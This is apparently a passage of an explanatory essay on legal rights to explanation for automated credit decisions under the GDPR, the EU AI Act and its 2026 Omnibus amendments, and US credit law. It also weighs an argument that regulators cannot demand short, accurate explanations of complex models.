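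The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc argues that this may limit its practical effect, because the GDPR contains an equivalent right. But Article 86 still seems to fill a gap. If a loan officer considers a model's recommendation before refusing a loan, the decision may not be fully automated, so the GDPR's right may not apply. Under Article 86, the borrower could find out how much the recommendation mattered.

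The consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR that way, but the requirement isn't in the text of Article 86 of the AI Act, and a vague summary of a decision's "main elements" might not be enough to challenge it.

### When the duties begin

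Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for lending models and the other systems on the Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards for complying with the Act were late.

The date for Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus didn't postpone the chapter that contains it, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. The right therefore formally exists already, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

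The Omnibus also limits the Act's effect on systems put on the market before the high-risk rules begin. The Act will apply to operators of these systems only if the design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Together, these provisions suggest that a borrower can't yet rely on Article 86 against a bank's current model, but this isn't explicit in any of them.

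A private bank that kept its old model could stay outside these rules for years. The amended article leaves unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. Retraining can alter every parameter in a network while leaving its layers and training program unchanged. The GDPR's right to an explanation has applied since 2018 and doesn't depend on whether the model has changed.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

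In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, has long required lenders to give the principal reasons, and doesn't let them say only that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and says lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" can be enough. The reasons must be the real ones, but this standard of explanation is much less demanding than a physicist's.

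The commentary allows lenders that use points to name the factors on which an applicant falls furthest below the average for people who only just qualify. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of employment and 18 for payment history, and the averages are 25 and 20. She is 15 points short on employment and 2 short on payment history, so the lender names employment first. A network with many interactions has no fixed number of points for each factor. The commentary also allows other methods that give similar results, but it is hard to say what "similar" means when nobody can apply the original method to the model.

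The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The CFPB said the law doesn't let lenders use an algorithm that prevents them from giving such reasons. In a footnote, it added that lenders who explain a model with a simpler approximation must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible for the more opaque models.

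The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, which still included it in June 2026. The agency also withdrew other guidance on refusals based on AI, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*.

The circular only interpreted the law, so its withdrawal left the Act and Regulation B unchanged. A lender that tells an applicant its model is too complicated to explain has still not given her a specific reason. But lenders no longer have the regulator's written position on complex models, and applicants can't point to it. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* explains that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once because its policy was generally not to issue guidance. The CFPB didn't dispute the documents' conclusions, and it left open whether to reinstate some of them.

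### Does any of this demand the impossible?

Rao argues that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. He relies on the complexity gap theorem, which states that any explanation with a shorter description than the model must be wrong somewhere. If regulators allow models of any complexity, some will have descriptions too long for a person to understand. Any explanation of those models that a person can understand will therefore contain an error, and Rao claims that for sufficiently complex models the error won't be negligible.

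The last step doesn't follow. Rao's minimum for the error is the smallest possible difference between the model's output and any other output. If a lending model offers loans in whole dollars, that difference is one dollar, however many parameters the model has. The proof therefore shows only that a short explanation must be wrong by at least a dollar for at least one possible applicant.

If a law allows every possible model, regulators can't promise a short, accurate global explanation of whatever a company builds, because the company could build a model that has memorised a million unrelated answers. They might still get such an explanation for a particular lending model.

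The existing laws mostly ask for something else:

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Person subject to a fully automated decision | How the company used her data to reach the result |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation that uses the system | How to interpret outputs, tested accuracy, known risks |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Person who oversees the system | Relevant abilities and limits, how to overrule or stop it |
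| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by a decision based on the system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US credit law | Refused applicant | The principal reasons |

None of these rules requires a completely faithful global explanation. Three of them concern a single decision, and Rao accepts that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones. The other two concern a system's general behaviour, but they require an explanation of its relevant limits rather than an account that predicts every output.

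Article 13 requires both transparency and accuracy, which Rao suggests may be contradictory. But the accuracy it requires is the model's own, such as how often it correctly predicts that a borrower will default. It sets no limit on how often an explanation of the model may be wrong, so a provider can meet both requirements.

Rao describes three ways for regulators to respond to the conflict. They can restrict models to those people can explain, accept some error in explanations, or give up on explanations that people can understand. The CFPB's circular took the first approach, though only for the reasons behind individual refusals. The AI Act seems to take the second without defining how much error is acceptable.

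Rao proposes that regulators specify that amount, the kind of explanation and the inputs it must cover, and set stricter limits for riskier uses. For example, a rule might require a bank to describe its model on one page and show that the description predicts the outcome for 95 per cent of last year's applicants. The bank could test this in an afternoon. But a strict limit might rule out the most accurate model for the uses where accuracy matters most, such as medical diagnosis.

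### What a very large model can comply with

A very large model can often meet a standard that requires a short, true account of one decision and tested facts about the system's limits. In the case of the applicant whose file contained someone else's court judgment, it was enough to know that the judgment changed the decision, and nobody needed to know how the network reached its answer.

The standard is harder to meet when changing any single fact would leave the decision the same. Suppose a model refuses a loan to anyone with at least two of three problems: a missed payment, a recent change of job and a court judgment. If an applicant has all three, a clerk who changes one at a time will still get a refusal each time, and may conclude that none of them matters. If there are 100 facts on file, a computer can test all 4,950 pairs in almost no time and find the three that reverse the decision.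 But a bank that named only the court judgment would give the applicant a true but misleading explanation, since removing the judgment wouldn't get her the loan. The European texts don't specify which of several true explanations a person should receive.

These laws also don't say how to show that an explanation describes what the system did. A language model can easily write a concise and intelligible reason for a bank's refusal. If that isn't the real reason, the bank will give the applicant a false explanation without knowing it. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, and these guidelines could set a test. But Article 86 and the GDPR's right to an explanation are outside those articles.

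The Omnibus comes closest to requiring complete explanations in the new powers it gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The AI Office supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company made both. It can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them. During certain inspections, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily income or turnover to obtain "correct or complete answers or explanations".

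An inspector might use these powers to ask why a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, even if nobody at the company knows. Because inspectors question staff, a complete answer most naturally means everything the company knows, including the tests it has run and what it has failed to find out. The regulation doesn't say whether such an answer would be enough.
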